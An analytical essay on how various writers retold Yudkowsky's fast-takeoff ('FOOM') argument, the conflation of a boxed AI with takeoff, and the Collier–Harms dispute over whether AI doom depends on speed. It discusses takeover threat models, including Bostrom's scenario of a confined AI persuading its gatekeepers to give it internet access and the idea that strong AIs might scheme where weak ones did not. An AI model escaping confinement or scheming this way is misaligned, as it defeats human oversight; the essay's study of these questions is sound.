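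LeCun also called the hard takeoff "utterly impossible", according to the comments on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*. One commenter also found Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios crazy but thought "utterly impossible" was too strong, and put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10 percent.

LeCun may have been thinking of a different argument of Yudkowsky's, that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky means the first AI able to take over the world, which might come after years of work with weaker ones. LeCun's retelling makes the try the moment when somebody presses the switch. Yudkowsky's own language made this easy to misread, because a reader who remembers "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" could suppose that he expected the whole takeoff to be that fast.

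### How the box got into the story

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski came closest to describing the sealed room. In October 2016 he gave a talk in Zagreb against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and published the text as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He reduced Bostrom's argument to six premises, ending with an AI that wants to improve itself and can do so at computer speed.

Cegłowski then tells a story about a team that builds a robot to tell jokes. At first the robot is barely funny, but it gets good enough to help with its own design. One Friday the researchers go home, and the robot spends the weekend rewriting the part of itself that is good at rewriting. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and the researchers die laughing at its first joke. In this story the robot gets no new data, extra hardware or help. Cegłowski admits it is a "caricature"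 and says he is telling it to vaccinate his audience against the idea.

His serious summary is much the same, however. A computer reaches human level, stops needing people, and keeps improving until it hits some natural limit. Only then does it persuade people to give it access to factories, make DNA for it or "simply let it connect to the Internet", so it must have become superintelligent offline. Cegłowski quotes Bostrom's book on what a superintelligence might do, but quotes no passage on how an AI would become one.

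Bostrom does describe an escape of this kind, but only for an AI whose builders have confined it to an isolated computer, perhaps for safety. He says such an AI may talk its gatekeepers into giving it an internet connection. Elsewhere in the book, he lists spare hardware and the huge stock of writing on the internet among the things that could make a takeoff fast. Cegłowski left out the condition and clearly merged the box with FOOM, treating a precaution that some builders might take as a stage of the forecast.

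The merger made some of his objections look stronger than they are. He points out that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* couldn't build a boat, even with a brilliant professor among them, and that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. Like Chollet's brain in a jar, these examples work well against a sealed AI, but they don't apply to an AI that can order chips from existing factories.

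Cegłowski had a better objection, which applies whether or not the AI is isolated. He observed that the successful AI systems of 2016 were fairly simple networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and that nobody could improve them by tweaking some part of the program, "short of retraining on even more data". In 2026 companies use AI to help design and train its successors, but the training still takes months.

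Proponents sometimes mixed the box and the forecast too. In Muehlhauser's sentence, someone plugs in a machine that is already superhuman, so, read literally, it describes a takeoff without an internet connection. This is weak evidence that he believed in isolation, because his point was how fast an AI would spread, and a server cluster can hold plenty of data and computing power. But readers had some reason to conclude from it that the institute expected an offline takeoff.

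The readers who defended Muehlhauser against Kruel went further. One wrote that the AI could plan how to spread "while still in an AI-box". Kruel asked how it could find flaws in software it didn't know existed. Another reader answered that it would presumably have copies of the software, or access to them. So even the scenario's defenders assumed that someone had given the boxed AI a good deal of outside information.

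Pinker wrote that an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, but this was his own objection, and he didn't make the mistake of attributing the vat to his opponents. He even supposed that the AI had access to the internet, and argued that reading all of it would not make the AI omniscient, because finite data can't contain an infinite universe of knowledge.

Pinker supported his point about cooperation by quoting Ramez Naam, who imagined an AI that instantly designs a faster chip but then needs factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. This is a good argument against endless growth in hardware, but a weaker one against an AI that improves its software or takes over existing chips, as Yudkowsky expected.

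LeCun's versions contain no box either. He and Pinker also added the claim that an AI would be superintelligent as soon as someone switched it on. Proponents had never asserted this, so neither merging nor softening explains the addition. Both men seem to have shortened the story to just its ending.

### Retellings by friendlier writers

Scott Alexander, a popular blogger in the same circle as Yudkowsky, had followed the 2008 debate as a new reader. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he retold it mainly as a disagreement about speed, without the sealed room. In his account, Hanson expects inventions to build on one another over decades, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, while Yudkowsky expects a very rapid rise, partly because people will add more computing power.

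*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* opposes the forecast but also leaves out the detail that the AI is sealed. It defines FOOM as an AI's rise from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or so.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible* in September 2025. She worries about superintelligent AI but disagrees with MIRI about much of it. She writes that Yudkowsky and Soares believe a single AI will pull far ahead, and that its ability to improve its own code will make the amount of computing power it has "largely irrelevant". That view comes close to describing an AI isolated from outside computing power.

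She cites no passage for it, and in both 2001 and 2013 Yudkowsky had counted extra hardware among the causes of a rapid rise. Her reading is also hard to reconcile with the book's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, which would be pointless if computing power hardly mattered. The limit makes more sense if they think a dangerous AI might need far fewer chips than today's data centres contain.

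| Retelling | Isolation | Locality | Small scale | Recursive self-improvement | Speed | Who is said to believe it | Text cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, about 2014 | implied | stated | – | – | stated | Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser | quotes both |
| Idle Words, 2016 | implied | implied | – | stated | stated | Bostrom | his book, but not on the takeoff |
| Popular Science, 2018 | – | implied | – | stated | an instant | "technology commentators" | none |
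| 21st Century Chronicle, 2023 | – | implied | – | – | minutes | nobody named | none |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | – | stated | – | – | a single event | "AI doomers" | none |
| Collier, 2025 | computing power only | stated | – | stated | stated | Yudkowsky, Soares, MIRI | the book and older posts |

Six examples are too few to show what critics usually did, but in these six, writers added isolation less often than the fatal switch. The fullest account of isolation is in a talk whose author admitted that he was exaggerating. The writers who named and quoted particular people stayed closer to what those people had said about speed.

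### Whether the argument still needs FOOM

Collier's main complaint about the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the fast takeoff, though she thinks their conclusion depends on it. Max Harms, a novelist and MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. His reply quotes an earlier version of her review, in which she called the intelligence explosion a key plank of MIRI's story and "load-bearing for everything that follows".

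Harms agreed that the institute had talked about rapid self-improvement since it was called the Singularity Institute, but denied that the case for danger rested on it. Yudkowsky also said that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier then revised her review, replacing "intelligence explosion" with "fast takeoff" where she discusses the book's argument, so she now treats speed rather than self-improvement as essential to it. She still thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about what his argument needs.

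Harms pointed to the story in the middle of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about AIs that can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until they have taken power from humanity. Collier found a fast takeoff in the same chapters. Both readings are possible because an AI can gain a lot of ability quickly without rewriting itself.

Collier and Harms disagree mainly about how many chances people will get. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from their failures with weaker systems. Harms agrees that this would help, but sees it as practice on easier problems, because people will have no experience with an AI strong enough to take over the world until the first one arrives, however slowly that happens. Harms compares this to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth, where engineers can use everything they have learned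 from earlier spacecraft but still get only one try. An AI too weak to take over might also have no reason to scheme, so years of good behaviour by weak AIs might show little about strong ones.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are ten generations of AI between today's systems and one that could take over, and that a safety method has a 99 percent chance of carrying over from each generation to the next. It then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten steps. If the chance at each step is 90 percent, the overall chance falls to about 35 percent. People can notice a failure and repair the method before the next step if the rise is gradual, but not if the AI goes through all ten generations in a week.

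Harms is therefore right that AI could be dangerous without FOOM. But a slow takeoff makes disaster less likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that disaster is nearly certain. To keep that claim without FOOM, they need another reason to think people would fail even with years to prepare. Harms suggested that Yudkowsky would say civilisation is too inadequate for the job. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky had said something similar in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The post's prediction that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI "or even try very hard" does not depend on the speed of takeoff.

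The institute's earlier writings only partly support Harms. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to plan for a rapid rise without expecting FOOM. But by 2008 he thought such a rise was probable, and in his argument the disaster would happen through a self-improving AI. Harms wrote that one of the most useful things about the new book was seeing that FOOM was *not* essential. The older writings can't have made this very clear if a MIRI researcher still found it helpful in 2025.

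Yudkowsky softened his position, but unevenly. In 2008 he predicted a "fast, local" jump, and in 2013 he treated the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. The online material for the 2025 book calls it "a hard call" whether one dominant AI will emerge, although Harms believes Yudkowsky's default guess is still that one will. Yudkowsky's view on speed has changed much less, as his exchange with Christiano in 2021 showed.

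This softening explains why Kruel's quotations can look out of date, and why Collier and Harms could disagree about what MIRI's argument was. It doesn't explain why Cegłowski's talk described the AI as isolated. Neither Collier nor Harms mentions an AI that has to develop in isolation, and Harms doesn't retract any such claim on MIRI's behalf.

### Whether anything could count against the argument

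If the case for disaster holds with or without FOOM, it is fair to ask what evidence would weaken it. Some critics say it has become unfalsifiable. Collier complains more mildly that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2008 Yudkowsky had little faith in neural networks, expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and thought it would end up with alien goals. Today's AIs are neural networks that learn from human writing, but he and Soares still expect alien goals. Cegłowski had gone further in 2016, calling AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment.

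At least the FOOM part of the argument has led to testable predictions. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent years there. The 2026 measurements also suggest that AI can speed up its own development for about a year without a sudden leap.

A failed prediction should usually change the conclusion as well. Suppose someone thinks that disaster is 95 percent likely after a fast takeoff and 60 percent likely after a slow one, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 80 percent. The overall risk is then

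0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

If new evidence lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 20 percent, the risk of disaster falls to 67 percent. Someone who still puts the risk at 88 percent needs a new reason, unless they think disaster is equally likely whether takeoff is fast or slow. That position is consistent, but it means that Yudkowsky's arguments for FOOM never added to the case for disaster.

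Researchers can also test part of what remains by checking whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next. Collier notes that hostile behaviour like that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 has become very rare in later systems, though she agrees that the same techniques might fail on much more capable ones. Nobody can safely test these methods on an AI that could take over the world.

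Cegłowski's own talk contains a good reply to his complaint about experiments. He begins with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and couldn't safely test this either. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they trusted the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable. The worry is still reasonable without one, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't justify being nearly certain.
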